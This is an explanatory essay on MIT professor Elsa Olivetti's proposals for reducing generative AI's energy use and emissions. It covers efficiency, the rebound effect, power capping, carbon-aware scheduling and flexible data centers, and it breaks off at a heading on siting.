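# Elsa Olivetti's proposals for reducing the environmental footprint of generative AI

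## Who Elsa Olivetti is and what she proposes

Elsa Olivetti is a professor of materials science and engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She studies how making and using materials affects the environment, and has recently turned to generative AI, software that produces text, images, video or code on request. It runs on large numbers of computers that use a lot of electricity. She and seven MIT colleagues described the problem in a paper, *The Climate and Sustainability Implications of Generative AI* (Bashir, Donti and colleagues, 2024), and a year later she presented an engineering program for addressing it.

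Olivetti came to the subject from battery research. She finished an MIT doctorate on electrode materials for lithium-ion batteries in 2007 and joined the faculty in 2014, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Elsa A. Olivetti*. She works with life cycle assessment (LCA), a standard method for adding up a product's environmental impacts from raw materials to disposal. In 2024 MIT made her director of the mission for decarbonizing energy and industry, one of six missions in its Climate Project. The mission covers the power grid, transport, manufacturing and computing. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's undated profile, *Elsa Olivetti*, lists her in that post and as strategic advisor to the MIT Climate and Sustainability Consortium, which brings the university together with companies.

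### Where the footprint arises

Most generative AI runs in data centers, which are temperature-controlled buildings full of servers, storage drives and network equipment. Developers first train a model by having computers process vast amounts of text or images and adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the output is good enough. Everyday use of the finished model is called inference, and every question someone types uses a little more electricity. The processors turn that electricity into heat, so the data center also needs cooling, which takes more power and often water. Before a data center can run, mines and chip factories have to supply the hardware and builders have to put up the buildings, and someone eventually has to dispose of it all.

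Operational carbon means the emissions from the electricity that runs and cools the computers. Embodied carbon means the emissions from making, transporting and disposing of the computers and the buildings that house them. Operational carbon is the easier one to calculate:

operational carbon = energy used × carbon intensity

Carbon intensity is the number of grams of carbon dioxide equivalent emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. It varies by place and by hour, depending on which power plants are running.

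For a worked example, take GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Zewe (2025), in *Explained*, an MIT News article, cites an estimate by researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, that training it took 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted about 552 tons of carbon dioxide. Those two numbers imply a carbon intensity of about 429 grams:

1,287,000 kWh × 429 g/kWh ≈ 552,000,000 g, or 552 metric tons

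On a very clean grid, at 50 grams per kilowatt-hour for example, the same training run would have emitted about 64 tons. The model and chips are the same in both cases, which is why the choice of where and when to compute matters. GPT-3 is far too old to be much of a guide to current models, and the 552 tons exclude all emissions from before the machines were switched on.

Bashir and his co-authors trace that missing part, the embodied impacts, mostly to the fabrication of high-performance processors and dense memory. Whether embodied or operational carbon is larger depends on the device. Manufacturing matters more for a phone, which sits idle much of the day, than for a data center server, which works hard for years. Bashir and colleagues expect embodied carbon to make up more of the total for both as hardware gets more efficient and electricity gets cleaner. If they are right, a plan that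 deals only with electricity will miss a growing share of the problem. Olivetti likewise told Zewe that the impact is "not just the electricity you consume when you plug the computer in."

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, updated its figures on data center electricity use in 2026. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts consumption at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, up 17 percent in a year. Total electricity demand grew by 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In the agency's central projection, data centers will use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3 percent of the world's electricity.

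AI accounts for a minority of this, but a fast-growing one. Consumption by AI-focused data centers, which use specialized processors to train and run models, rose by 50 percent in 2025. The agency expects it to triple by 2030, to around 465 TWh, or just under half of all data center use. That implies a share of a little under a third in 2025. These shares are only a rough measure of AI's consumption because they count AI-focused sites, and ordinary data centers run some AI too. They also include AI that is not generative.

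Data centers also add far more demand to some local grids than global averages suggest. Siddharth Singh, who co-leads the IEA's work on AI, said in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* that data centers use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity today but 20 to 30 percent in Ireland and Northern Virginia. The IEA projects that data center emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2 percent of power-sector emissions by then, so they are a modest part of the global climate problem.

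### The 2024 paper

Olivetti and her colleagues wrote their paper for an MIT collection on generative AI, in response to the university's call for work on the technology's good and bad effects. Noman Bashir, a computing researcher at MIT, is the first of the eight authors. Olivetti is listed last, as senior authors usually are, and Zewe describes her as the senior author. The others include specialists in power grids, chips and data center systems. It is a position paper in which the authors review other people's numbers and make an argument, without reporting any measurements of their own.

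They start with four reasons why generative AI is growing so fast. One is its perceived benefits. Easy-to-use chatbots convinced the public and investors that every sector would gain. They stress the word "perceived" because the investment came before the evidence. They add that companies can use the promise of future benefits to argue against regulation now, or to put off cleaner alternatives.

The authors also discuss consolidation in the industry. Better models have needed bigger computing systems, which favors the few companies able to pay for them. According to figures the authors cite, Microsoft and Meta each bought three times as many of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) in the third quarter of 2023 as Amazon or Google, which bought 50,000 each. The authors think a handful of large operators could run more efficiently and would be easier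 to audit, but that it is harder to design incentives that change their behavior.

Limited regulation is the third driver. Olivetti and her coauthors read the European Union's AI Act as requiring an account of AI systems' emissions without explicitly calling for limits. They also say that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main international framework for emissions reporting, is poorly suited to the technology sector, so companies substantially underreport their emissions. Regulators pay even less attention to water.

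The last driver is efficiency. Faster chips cut the time and cost of computing, as did better model designs such as "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each request. Developers used the savings to build larger models and reach more users. Economists call it a rebound effect when an efficiency gain leads to extra use that cancels part of the saving, and the Jevons paradox when the extra use cancels all of it.

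This leads to the paper's central claim that efficiency alone is not enough and that a narrow focus on it can make matters worse by encouraging growth. The argument assumes that demand is "relentless". Bashir and colleagues report that data center electricity use rose only from 194 to 204 TWh between 2010 and 2018, while capacity grew sixfold, and that it then reached 460 TWh in 2022. Part of that jump is probably due to a change of method rather than to efficiency gains falling behind demand, because the figures before and after it come from different estimators. Elsewhere in the paper, Bashir and colleagues note that published estimates for 2018 alone run from about 200 to more than 900 TWh.

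They also cite an outdated forecast, an earlier IEA range of 620 to 1,050 TWh for 2026, with a central figure just over 800. (Zewe later gave the top of that range as the expected value.) Consumption was 485 TWh in 2025, and another year of 17 percent growth would bring it to about 570 TWh in 2026, below the bottom of the range. The comparison is inexact because the older range also depended on cryptocurrency. Still, they were right that consumption would rise, though they overestimated the pace. It is growing more than five times as fast as electricity use in general, which is enough to support their argument without the faster growth they expected.

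Olivetti and her colleagues want a benefit–cost evaluation in addition to efficiency. It would compare an AI application's benefits and harms with those of whatever people did before it existed. The paper asks engineers to "keep making strides" with leaner algorithms and better hardware, and gives other jobs to company boards, lawmakers, energy suppliers, economists, social scientists and civil society groups.

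Olivetti and her co-authors want AI development to be slower and more deliberate, but they do not want to stop it. They call advocacy of an outright halt "impractical", citing the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, called for a pause on giant AI experiments. They spend one sentence on this and give no reasons, which is a bit thin for a paper that describes the present course as unsustainable. In the abstract, they refer to evaluation frameworks that "encourage (or require)" AI to serve social and environmental goals, but they do not specify who would impose the requirement or what should happen to an application that fails the evaluation.

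### From argument to engineering agenda

In April 2025 Olivetti spoke to the MIT AI Hardware Program, which connects the university's researchers with companies. Her slides, MIT's *The Climate and Sustainability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), have the same title as the paper and a rather different content. The opening slide presents the data center problem as an opportunity for the whole university to work with industry, and calls for linking chip design to workflow management, data center architecture, the building and the power plant. Olivetti then divides the work into six areas. For most of them she showed projects by named colleagues:

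| Work area | What it covers | Examples from the slides |
|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | Round-the-clock power from non-fossil sources; cost and reliability of energy and storage | Emilio Baglietto: data centers designed together with nuclear plants on a local grid |
| Compute demand | Simulating and prototyping hardware and software, from chip to full system | Adam Belay: running multi-step AI workflows with less energy; Vivienne Sze and Joel Emer: modeling chips that compute inside memory |
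| Load and operations | Power electronics; shifting work in time and place | Samantha Coday: compact voltage converters; Priya Donti: machine learning for running power grids |
| Built environment | Air and liquid cooling, siting, building systems | Les Norford and Caitlin Mueller: building frames that shed heat |
| Market design and policy | Grid connection, new capacity, electricity rates | Mert Demirer: where data centers locate; Chris Knittel: how they affect the power system |
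| Metrics | Measures to guide choices at each layer of a computer system | Noman Bashir: the carbon footprint of one Nvidia chip, the H100 |

These are her colleagues' projects. Olivetti's contribution in the talk was to select them, organize them into one framework and argue that they belong together. One slide lists more than thirty MIT researchers by area, but it has no heading for metrics, the area closest to her own field. The H100 footprint appears on a separate slide about life cycle impacts, and its place in the table is inferred from its subject.

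The levels are considered together because a decision at one changes the options at all the others. According to the slides, a conventional processor needs 250 to 500 watts and a GPU up to 1,000, so a company that fills a hall with GPUs has more heat to remove from the same floor space. It may have to switch from air cooling to liquid cooling, which changes the building, and it needs more power from the local grid. Chip designers also face a trade-off between embodied and operational carbon. New chips may use less electricity for the same work, but manufacturing them emits carbon, and the machines they replace may have had years of life left.

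The 2024 paper described the impacts of AI as reaching beyond the computer to supply chains, power systems and society, but it gave engineers and energy companies only a paragraph or two each. Most of the program in the talk expands on those paragraphs. One slide, credited to Bashir, describes the current paradigm as one that "assumes unlimited and reliable power" and questions whether this can or should persist. It restates the paper's criticism of unchecked growth as a problem electrical engineers can work on.

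The emphasis shifted between the paper and the MIT slides. Much of the agenda consists of efficiency improvements, which the paper calls insufficient, and the energy supply projects would provide cleaner power without reducing how much AI consumes. The benefit–cost argument appears on only one slide, near the end. Its wording closely follows the paper's abstract, except that the frameworks now "encourage" better development, where the abstract had "encourage or require". This omission may mean little, since the slide is abbreviated and was meant for an industry audience. But anyone who knows Olivetti's position only from the MIT slides would think it more purely technical than it is in the paper.

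Press coverage also includes claims and proposals from people other than Olivetti. In the MIT News article of January 2025, Zewe quotes her twice, once on the system-wide consequences of AI and once on the need for better ways to understand its trade-offs. The more specific claims come from Bashir, including that companies are building data centers so fast that the new ones will have to run mostly on fossil fuels. MIT News's follow-up article on solutions, published in September 2025, reports the work of Olivetti's colleagues and does not quote her.

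## More efficient models and hardware, and whether they cut total energy use

Olivetti and her co-authors want engineers to keep making AI more efficient, although they doubt this will reduce its total energy use. Greater efficiency lowers the energy needed for each task, such as training a model or answering a question, but total use also depends on how many tasks people run.

### How the savings arise

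Bashir and colleagues first name transfer learning and fine-tuning, which both reuse a trained model. A company that needs a model for legal documents can take one that already handles English and train it a little further on contracts. This takes a small fraction of the computing needed to train a new model, but it only saves energy if the company would otherwise have trained its own. It also doesn't reduce the energy used to answer each question, which still runs through a big general-purpose model. Bashir and colleagues cite estimates that such models may use at least twice as much energy as models built for one task.

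A mixture-of-experts model splits parts of its network into blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each word or word fragment. If two of eight experts run at a time, those parts of the network need about a quarter of the calculations that running all eight would take. All eight still have to be in memory, so holding the model doesn't take much less hardware. Developers have also used the technique to build much larger models, with trillions of parameters.

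GPUs are becoming more efficient, but each one also draws more power. Zewe (2025), in *Responding to the climate impact of generative AI*, reports an estimate by Neil Thompson, director of MIT's FutureTech research project, that the computation GPUs do per joule of energy has been increasing by 50 to 60 percent a year. Olivetti's slides gave 1,000 watts as the upper end for a GPU, but Tchakoute and Tadonki (2026), in *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026*, list an Nvidia chip at 1,400 watts and an AMD chip at 1,600. A company that replaces its old chips one for one and keeps the new ones busy therefore gets far more computing but also uses more electricity.

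### Two examples from Olivetti's slides

The biggest saving in Olivetti's slides comes from her colleague Adam Belay's work on AI workflows, in which several models and software tools handle one request together. Developers usually choose the model and chip for each step in advance. *Towards Resource-Efficient Compound AI Systems* (Chaudhry, Choukse and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype called Murakkab that makes these choices automatically and runs steps in parallel where possible. Belay is one of the paper's six authors, four of whom work at Microsoft.

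The researchers tested Murakkab on a single job, listing the objects shown or mentioned in videos. The baseline workflow, which processed scenes one after another on two servers with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each, took 285 seconds and used 155 watt-hours. Murakkab took 83 seconds and used 34 watt-hours, with the same output and accuracy. The slide's figures of "3.4 times faster" and "4.5 times more energy-efficient" come from this comparison.

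The 4.5-fold reduction somewhat overstates the saving, because Chaudhry and colleagues measured only GPU energy. The 34-watt-hour version had moved speech recognition from GPUs to 64 CPU cores, whose energy they didn't count. With speech recognition on a GPU, Murakkab used 43 watt-hours, which is 3.6 times less than the baseline.

Dividing energy by time gives an average GPU power draw of about 1,960 watts in the baseline and about 2,010 watts in the 43-watt-hour version, so the saving came from finishing sooner. Whether the data center then uses less electricity depends on what the GPUs do next. If another job starts on them immediately, the operator gets more work done for about the same electricity.

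In July 2026, Chaudhry, Choukse and colleagues reported a fuller test in *Murakkab*, running video questions, code generation and math problems with request patterns at the scale of a commercial service. The Murakkab system used up to 3.7 times less energy than LangGraph, an existing framework for building such workflows, while meeting the same quality and speed targets. *FlowMesh* (2025) describes a separate system that cut energy use by up to half. These are best cases, but current workflows do seem to waste a lot of energy.

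The slide on computing inside memory gives no figure for energy savings. An ordinary chip repeatedly fetches a model's parameters from memory, and moving them takes a significant part of the energy. In a compute-in-memory chip, the parameters stay in memory and the calculations happen there. In a common design, the chip sends inputs as voltages along rows of memory cells, each cell multiplies its input by the value it stores, and the results add up along each column. Converters then turn the sums back into digital numbers, which also uses some energy.

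In *CiMLoop*, Andrulis, Emer and Sze (2024) present software for comparing such designs before anyone manufactures them. They measured its accuracy on ResNet18, an image-recognition network, where its energy estimates differed by 3 percent on average from those of a slower, more detailed simulator. A simpler method, which assumes that each operation always uses the same amount of energy, was off by 28 percent.

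One of their results supports Olivetti's case for designing the levels together. The memory array that used the least energy by itself led to higher energy use across the whole system than a larger array, which could hold more parameters and so reduce traffic to the rest of the memory. These results do not establish how much energy a chatbot could save.

### Power limits and early stopping

Vijay Gadepally, a senior scientist at MIT Lincoln Laboratory who is not among the authors of Olivetti's paper, works on simpler measures. One is to cap the power each GPU may draw. Chips need disproportionately more power for their last bit of speed, so a moderate cap saves more energy than it costs in time. Zhao, Samsi and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI*, a paper from Gadepally's group, compared capped and uncapped GPUs:

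| Work | Power cap | Energy saved | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training three models on V100 GPUs | 200 W | 10–20% | under 5% |
| Same | 100 W | 40–60% | 30–40% |
| Generating text with LLaMA 65B on A100 GPUs | 175 W | 22–24% | 5–8% |
| Same | 150 W | 33–35% | 15–22% |

The V100's normal limit on their system was 250 watts. Savings vary with the setup. *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (McDonald, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports earlier tests by the same group, in which a 150-watt cap saved only 12.5 percent of the energy used to train BERT, a language model. The later tests saved about 15 percent with a looser cap of 200 watts.

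The effect was smaller across a whole supercomputer. Zhao and colleagues compared 19,676 capped jobs with about 103,500 uncapped ones. After matching similar jobs, they found that capping reduced average power by a little under 5 watts, or about 7 percent of the 70 watts a typical job drew. Many jobs used their GPU so lightly that they probably never reached the cap. Zhao and colleagues also warned that users who notice a slowdown may submit extra jobs, which could cancel the saving.

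Zewe's article gives a much larger figure, saying that GPUs can be turned down to "about three-tenths the energy" with minimal impact. That would be a 70 percent cut, more than the 100-watt cap achieved. Gadepally's own figure, in MIT News' *Q&A*, is a cut of 20 to 30 percent, so the article probably misstates a cut of three-tenths as a cut to three-tenths.

Gadepally's group also found that about half the electricity for training a model is used to gain the last 2 or 3 percentage points of accuracy. Stopping training early would save much of it, and Gadepally suggests that 70 percent accuracy might be enough for a shop's product recommendations. The leading AI companies seem unlikely to accept this for their main models, since they compete on those last few points. Stopping bad runs is easier to accept. Researchers may train many candidate models to find two or three good ones, and a tool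 from Gadepally's group avoided about 80 percent of the wasted computing with no loss of accuracy.

### Energy per request, and why price is a poor guide to it

Recent measurements show that the energy used for one request depends on how the software handles it, and that extra model calls add up quickly. *Energy-Aware Agentic Orchestration for Multi-Site Service Deployment* (2026) compares ways for an AI agent to handle requests to deploy services. An agent that made a single attempt at choosing its tools used 48 joules of GPU energy for a simple request and 264 for a complex one (0.01 to 0.07 watt-hours). Agents that first made a plan and then carried it out used 449 to 1,476 joules (0.12 to 0.41 watt-hours), and agents that alternated between reasoning and acting used roughly 8 to 12 times as much as the single attempt. The single attempt is not a real alternative, because it didn't produce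 anything the system could act on.

In Chaudhry and colleagues' 2026 charts, answering a question about a video uses up to about 1.2 watt-hours and generating a piece of code up to about 8, depending on the model, chips and settings. In their coding workflow, the most accurate model typically generated about 20,000 word fragments per request, while another generated 2,500. Energy use per request can therefore rise even as each calculation takes less energy, if developers use the savings for longer reasoning and more steps.

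The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen roughly tenfold a year or more, according to widely reported estimates. But the price also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit, and a company can lower it without saving energy by accepting a thinner margin. Electricity is a tiny part of the cost. The video requests in Chaudhry and colleagues' charts cost up to about 40 cents, while 1.2 watt-hours of electricity costs about a hundredth of a cent at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

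Thompson's estimates are a better guide to energy. He told Zewe that model efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, or 2.5 to 2.8 times a year. Multiplying this by the yearly improvement in GPUs gives a combined gain of about 3.8 to 4.5 times a year. The real figure is probably lower, because this assumes that the two gains multiply and that data centers adopt the newest models and chips immediately. That is still very fast, but much slower than the fall in prices.

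### The rebound argument

The arithmetic of rebound is short:

total energy = energy per task × number of tasks

If energy per task falls tenfold and the number of tasks rises fifteenfold, the total is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 times what it was, so energy use has risen by half. Whether the efficiency gain is to blame depends on how many tasks people would have run without it:

| Growth in tasks without the gain | Total energy without the gain | Total energy with the gain | Effect of the gain |
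|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 | 50% more energy |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5 | 1.5 | No difference |
| Fivefold | 5 | 1.5 | 70% less energy |

Energy use rises by 50% in every row. The efficiency gain caused the entire increase in the top row, but in the bottom row it prevented a much larger increase.

Bashir and colleagues give reasons to expect a strong rebound. When they wrote, a third of the world's people were still offline, so demand was far from saturated, and shortages of chips, equipment and grid power were holding back supply. The shortages matter because a company with more customers than it can serve will run its data centers at full load however efficient its models are. A more efficient model then lets it answer more questions but saves no electricity.

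The rebound should also vary in size between measures. A more efficient model needs less chip time, which is expensive, so the provider can charge less and people will use it more. A power cap mainly saves electricity, which is cheap, and slows the chip slightly. It gives customers little reason to use more AI, so extra use should cancel less of the energy saving.

### What the historical figures show

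Bashir and colleagues write that efficiency gains have not reduced generative AI's energy consumption "because of the implications of rebound effects and the Jevons paradox", which is a stronger claim than saying that rebound is likely. The two works they cite for this, from 2018 and 2020, predate the chatbots they are writing about.

Their electricity figures don't establish it either. Data center electricity use barely rose between 2010 and 2018 despite the sixfold growth in capacity, so energy per unit of capacity fell by more than 80 percent. I read this as efficiency holding down energy use while demand grew. Calling it a complete rebound because the total did not fall requires believing that, without better efficiency, computing would have hardly grown during the decade when video streaming and cloud services took off.

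The next figure, 460 TWh in 2022, is not comparable with the earlier ones because it covers more than data centres. The IEA, as quoted in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024), attributes it to "data centres, cryptocurrencies, and artificial intelligence" together. Without cryptocurrency mining and data networks, the estimate for 2022 was 240 to 340 TWh, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2024*. On that estimate, consumption grew by 18 to 67 percent from 2018 to 2022, compared with 125 percent using the paper's figures.

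Later data also cast doubt on the 2022 figure. The IEA puts data centers' electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17 percent from 2024. That implies about 415 TWh for 2024, less than data centers had supposedly used in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so hardly any of the growth up to that year can be due to people using chatbots.

The paper also reports that the capacity of data centers under construction in North America rose from 2,688 to 5,341 megawatts during 2023. The MIT News explainer, which also appears on MIT Climate, describes these figures as the "power requirements of data centers in North America", which would mean the whole industry's demand doubled in a year. That can't be right, because running 5,341 megawatts all year would take only 47 TWh, while Olivetti's slides put data centers at 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, or roughly 175 TWh. The construction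 figure is good evidence that companies expected rapid growth, but it doesn't show why they expected it.

### Telling rebound apart from other growth

Thompson calls making models more efficient "the single-most important thing you can do" to reduce AI's environmental impact. He uses the word "negaflop" for a calculation that a better algorithm makes unnecessary, and he expects much smaller models to do today's hard tasks within a few years. He is surely right that greater efficiency saves energy on a fixed task, but his argument is weaker for total energy use, because people may not stick to today's tasks.

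Still, growth that follows an efficiency gain may have other causes. AI models have become better as well as cheaper to run, companies have built them into products that people already use, and investors have paid for data centers in the hope of future profits. If energy per task fell to a quarter of its previous level in 2025, roughly in line with Thompson's trends, then the 50 percent rise in consumption by AI-focused data centers implies that the number of tasks grew about sixfold. We can't tell from those totals how much of that growth would have happened without the efficiency gains.

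A staged rollout could help to show whether more efficient models cut total energy use. A provider could move some randomly chosen customers to a more efficient version of the same model, pass on the lower cost, and leave everyone else on the old version for a few months. If energy per task fell by half and the first group's use rose by 30 percent relative to the others, their energy use would be 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 of what it would have been, a saving of 35 percent. If their use more than doubled relative to the others, their total energy use would rise. Answer quality would have to stay the same, because otherwise customers might use the new version more for its better answers rather than its lower price.

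Such a trial would miss slower effects, such as new businesses that are viable only once AI is cheap. To measure those, economists would need several years of data on prices, energy per task and usage, and would have to compare services where efficiency improved suddenly with similar ones where it didn't. A provider short of chips would also have to track how it used the freed capacity, since it may use it to answer other customers' requests.

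## Scheduling, siting and cooling data centers

Data center operators can also lower emissions without making the computing more efficient. One way is carbon-aware scheduling, which means choosing when, where or on which machine a job runs. They can delay a training run until solar farms are producing at midday, send it to a region with hydropower, or assign it to the most efficient server in the building. Olivetti co-wrote a paper on the choice of server. Her slides cover shifting jobs in time and place, along with siting, cooling and power supply, mostly as her colleagues' work.

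### Choosing a server

Bashir, Gohil and colleagues (2024), in *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy*, asked which measure of carbon a scheduler should use when it assigns jobs to servers. Olivetti is one of the seven authors. One candidate is Software Carbon Intensity (SCI), which the Green Software Foundation introduced to cover a job's whole footprint:

SCI = (energy × carbon intensity + embodied share) per unit of work

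The unit of work might be one answered question or one training run. The embodied share depends on how much of the server the job uses and for how long. If making a server emitted 1,000 kilograms and the server lasts five years, a job that uses half of it for one year has an embodied share of 100 kilograms.

For scheduling, the authors prefer Operational SCI (oSCI), which drops the embodied share. They borrow the argument from economics, where a sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. The emissions from making a server are sunk in the same way. Their example has two servers, one from 2019 and one from 2023, in grams of carbon dioxide per year for each point of benchmark performance:

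| | Old server | New server |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied share | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Operational carbon | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| SCI | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Total for both servers if this one runs the job | 1.39 | 1.12 |

A scheduler that minimizes SCI picks the old server, even though this leads to higher total emissions. The total includes the factory emissions of both servers (0.11 + 0.45) whichever one runs, so it is 1.39 with the old server and 1.12 with the new one, a 24 percent increase for choosing the old server. The emissions that the scheduler can still affect are 48 percent higher with the old server.

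The researchers then compared the metrics on an inventory of 740 MIT servers, with 15 types of processor and an average age of 9.5 years. The newest type, bought in 2021, is the second most efficient but ranks only seventh by SCI. It comes just behind a 2017 processor that emits 1.76 times as much operational carbon for the same work, going by the paper's table. (The text gives 1.37 times, which doesn't match.)

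Scheduling by SCI increased the data center's footprint by up to nearly 30 percent. The increase disappears when the servers are all idle or all busy, because the scheduler then has no choice to make. Bashir and colleagues report an increase of 15 percent or more for the 40 to 80 percent utilization in their job records. That can't hold across the whole range, because under one of their two methods of spreading embodied carbon over time, the increase drops to 5 percent at 78 percent utilization.

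The study has other limits. It covers only conventional processors, so the results may not apply to GPUs. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that it also leaves out the carbon from memory, drives and the rest of the server. They placed each job once, as if it would never finish, rather than replaying a year of jobs starting and finishing.

Carbon intensity matters even more. The two-server example uses 14 grams per kilowatt-hour and the MIT case 10, both far cleaner than most grids. On dirtier power, operational carbon makes up more of the SCI score, and at some point SCI favors the efficient server too. In the example this happens at about 18 grams:

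- old server: 0.11 + 0.83 × 18/14 ≈ 1.18
- new server: 0.45 + 0.56 × 18/14 = 1.17

For the 740 MIT servers, the two metrics give identical rankings above about 60 grams. Counting whole servers would raise these thresholds, perhaps by a lot. Still, at the 429 grams implied by the GPT-3 estimate, the gap in embodied carbon between the two example servers would have to be about 24 times larger for SCI to rank the wrong one first. oSCI is the better metric for scheduling, as the authors argue, but on their figures the mistake it prevents mostly affects data centers with very clean power.

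The sunk-carbon argument also assumes that the servers have already been bought. AI companies are buying hardware very quickly, and a job that takes the last free server may bring forward the next purchase, whose embodied carbon isn't sunk yet. That still doesn't make SCI a good scheduling metric, because companies buy servers to meet demand at the busiest hours, and a job adds to that demand whichever existing server it runs on. It would make more sense to count a share of the next server's embodied carbon against jobs run at peak hours and none against jobs run at quiet times.

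Bashir and colleagues treat purchasing as a separate decision and suggest using SCI to compare an existing server with a possible replacement. But this repeats the fallacy on a smaller scale, because scrapping the old server doesn't recover its embodied carbon. The right comparison in their example is 0.83 for keeping the old server against 1.01 for buying the new one. Keeping the old server is better at a carbon intensity of 14 grams per kilowatt-hour, but replacing it is better above about 23.

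### Choosing an hour or a region

In theory, moving jobs between regions can cut emissions far more than delaying the jobs. Sukprasert, Souza and colleagues (2024) studied 123 regions in *On the Limitations of Carbon-Aware Temporal and Spatial Workload Shifting in the Cloud*. Running everything in the cleanest region would cut emissions by 96 percent, but no region has room for the world's computing. If half of all capacity were idle and available for moved jobs, the cut would fall to 52 percent, which is still much more than practical delays achieve.

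In *Untangling the Carbon-Cost Tradeoffs and Stampede Effect Challenges in Cloud Computing*, Hanafy, Sukprasert and colleagues measured how much emissions fall when users accept more network delay. They ran a small web service for a client in Nevada. Allowing an extra 10 milliseconds of delay cut emissions by 45 percent, because a data center in Los Angeles could handle the requests. Allowing 70 milliseconds cut them by 94 percent, mostly by using data centers in Ontario and Quebec. Chatbot users would hardly notice either delay, although privacy laws may stop companies from sending data abroad.

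Operators can delay training jobs until cleaner power is available, but longer delays bring diminishing returns. On California's grid, letting a job finish up to 24 hours late cut emissions by at most 29 percent. A 12-hour job needed 25 extra hours to cut emissions by 25 percent, and four times as long to cut them by another 10 percentage points.

A more serious problem arises when many users move their jobs to the same clean hours or regions, which Hanafy and colleagues call a stampede. They simulated 158,000 training jobs from the Chinese company Alibaba. Letting each job wait up to 24 hours cut carbon emissions by 25 percent but raised peak demand for computers 3.5-fold. When North American users instead moved their jobs to the cleanest region, peak demand there rose as much as tenfold.

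These peaks assume unlimited capacity, so real ones would be lower. Jobs would have to queue, which loses some of the saving, or the provider would have to buy more servers. Suppose a data center emits 80 units of operational carbon and 20 of embodied carbon, and has just enough servers for its normal peak. Time shifting would save about 20 units, but having 3.5 times as many servers would add 50 units of embodied carbon. Exempting jobs under an hour is a partial fix, which lowered the peak by 40 percent and kept 85 percent of the carbon saving.

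Schedulers can also reduce the delays by postponing work more selectively. *Carbon- and Precedence-Aware Scheduling for Data Processing Clusters* (Lechowicz, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), which Olivetti did not co-author, presents PCAPS, a scheduler for data processing work such as preparing text to train a model. PCAPS runs steps that hold up other work even when electricity is carbon-intensive, and postpones less urgent ones. In tests using records from six power grids, it cut carbon by 32.9 percent on average. The average job took 38 percent longer, but the whole batch finished only 1.3 percent later. This suits a company that needs the full dataset by Friday better than an analyst waiting on each job. The carbon measure counts only machines at work, so emissions from idle ones could reduce the saving.

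Companies have been slow to adopt these measures. In 2024, Bashir and colleagues knew of only one notable case among the largest cloud companies, a system at Google.

### Flexible data centers and the power grid

The scheduling studies treat the grid as fixed and multiply electricity use by carbon intensity. But if enough data centers move their demand, different power plants will run, and over the years companies will build and close different ones. Christopher Knittel, an MIT economist whose work appears on Olivetti's slides, studied these effects without her. *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (Knittel, Senga and Wang, 2025) uses a model that finds the cheapest mix of power plants and the cheapest way to run them. In its most flexible case, data centers could move 20 percent of their demand by up to 24 hours.

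The journal version came out in June 2026, and Dizikes (2026), in *How data centers can better manage energy use*, an MIT News article, reports its main results. Together the two sources give:

| Region | Wind and solar share | Effect of data center growth by 2030 on emissions | Effect of flexibility on emissions | Cost saving from flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 54% | 58% higher | Up to 40% lower | Up to 5% |
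| Mid-Atlantic | 22% | 20% higher | Up to 3% higher | Up to 4% |
| Western states | 33% | 24% higher | Up to 3% higher | Up to 2% |

Flexible data centers flatten the demand left over after wind and solar. This makes renewables more valuable, because less of their output is wasted, but it also helps coal plants, which run most cheaply at a steady output. In the Mid-Atlantic, coal plants' average output rose from 50 to 59 percent of capacity. In Texas, the effect on renewables was so much larger than the effect on coal that emissions could end up about 5 percent lower than with no new data centers (1.58 × 0.6 ≈ 0.95).

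The Texas result depends heavily on cheap renewables. When Knittel and colleagues raised the cost of renewables by 30 percent, the wind and solar share fell to 21 percent and the emissions benefit disappeared. Flexible data centers lowered costs in every case, but they may not benefit the climate everywhere.

In demand response, the simplest form of this flexibility, a customer cuts or moves its electricity use when the grid is short of power, for example by pausing a training run or lowering the power caps on its GPUs. According to Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility*, Duke University researchers estimated that the US grid may have room for more than 100 gigawatts of new demand without major expansion if the new customers are flexible. Avoiding new power plants saves money, but existing fossil plants may still have to run more.

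Mazumder and Sang (2026) simulated a 2,000-node test grid in *System-Level Impacts of Flexible Data Center Load Scheduling*. They found that deferrable jobs moved to hours when electricity was cheaper and renewable power was typically plentiful, while urgent jobs ran as usual. In Knittel's Mid-Atlantic case, however, the cheap hours also included coal power.

Olivetti's slides include Knittel's point that a single firm offering flexibility would lose out to its competitors, while consumers and firms would both gain if all firms did so. He told Dizikes that regulators could encourage flexibility through a policy called "connect and manage", which connects a data center to the grid sooner if it agrees to reduce its demand at certain hours. Knittel expects technology firms to accept, since they would rather start a year earlier and slow down for a few hours a day than wait. That seems plausible,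 since idle GPUs are expensive. But where coal is the cheap alternative, the policy would also have to require new clean supply to cut emissions.

### Where to build

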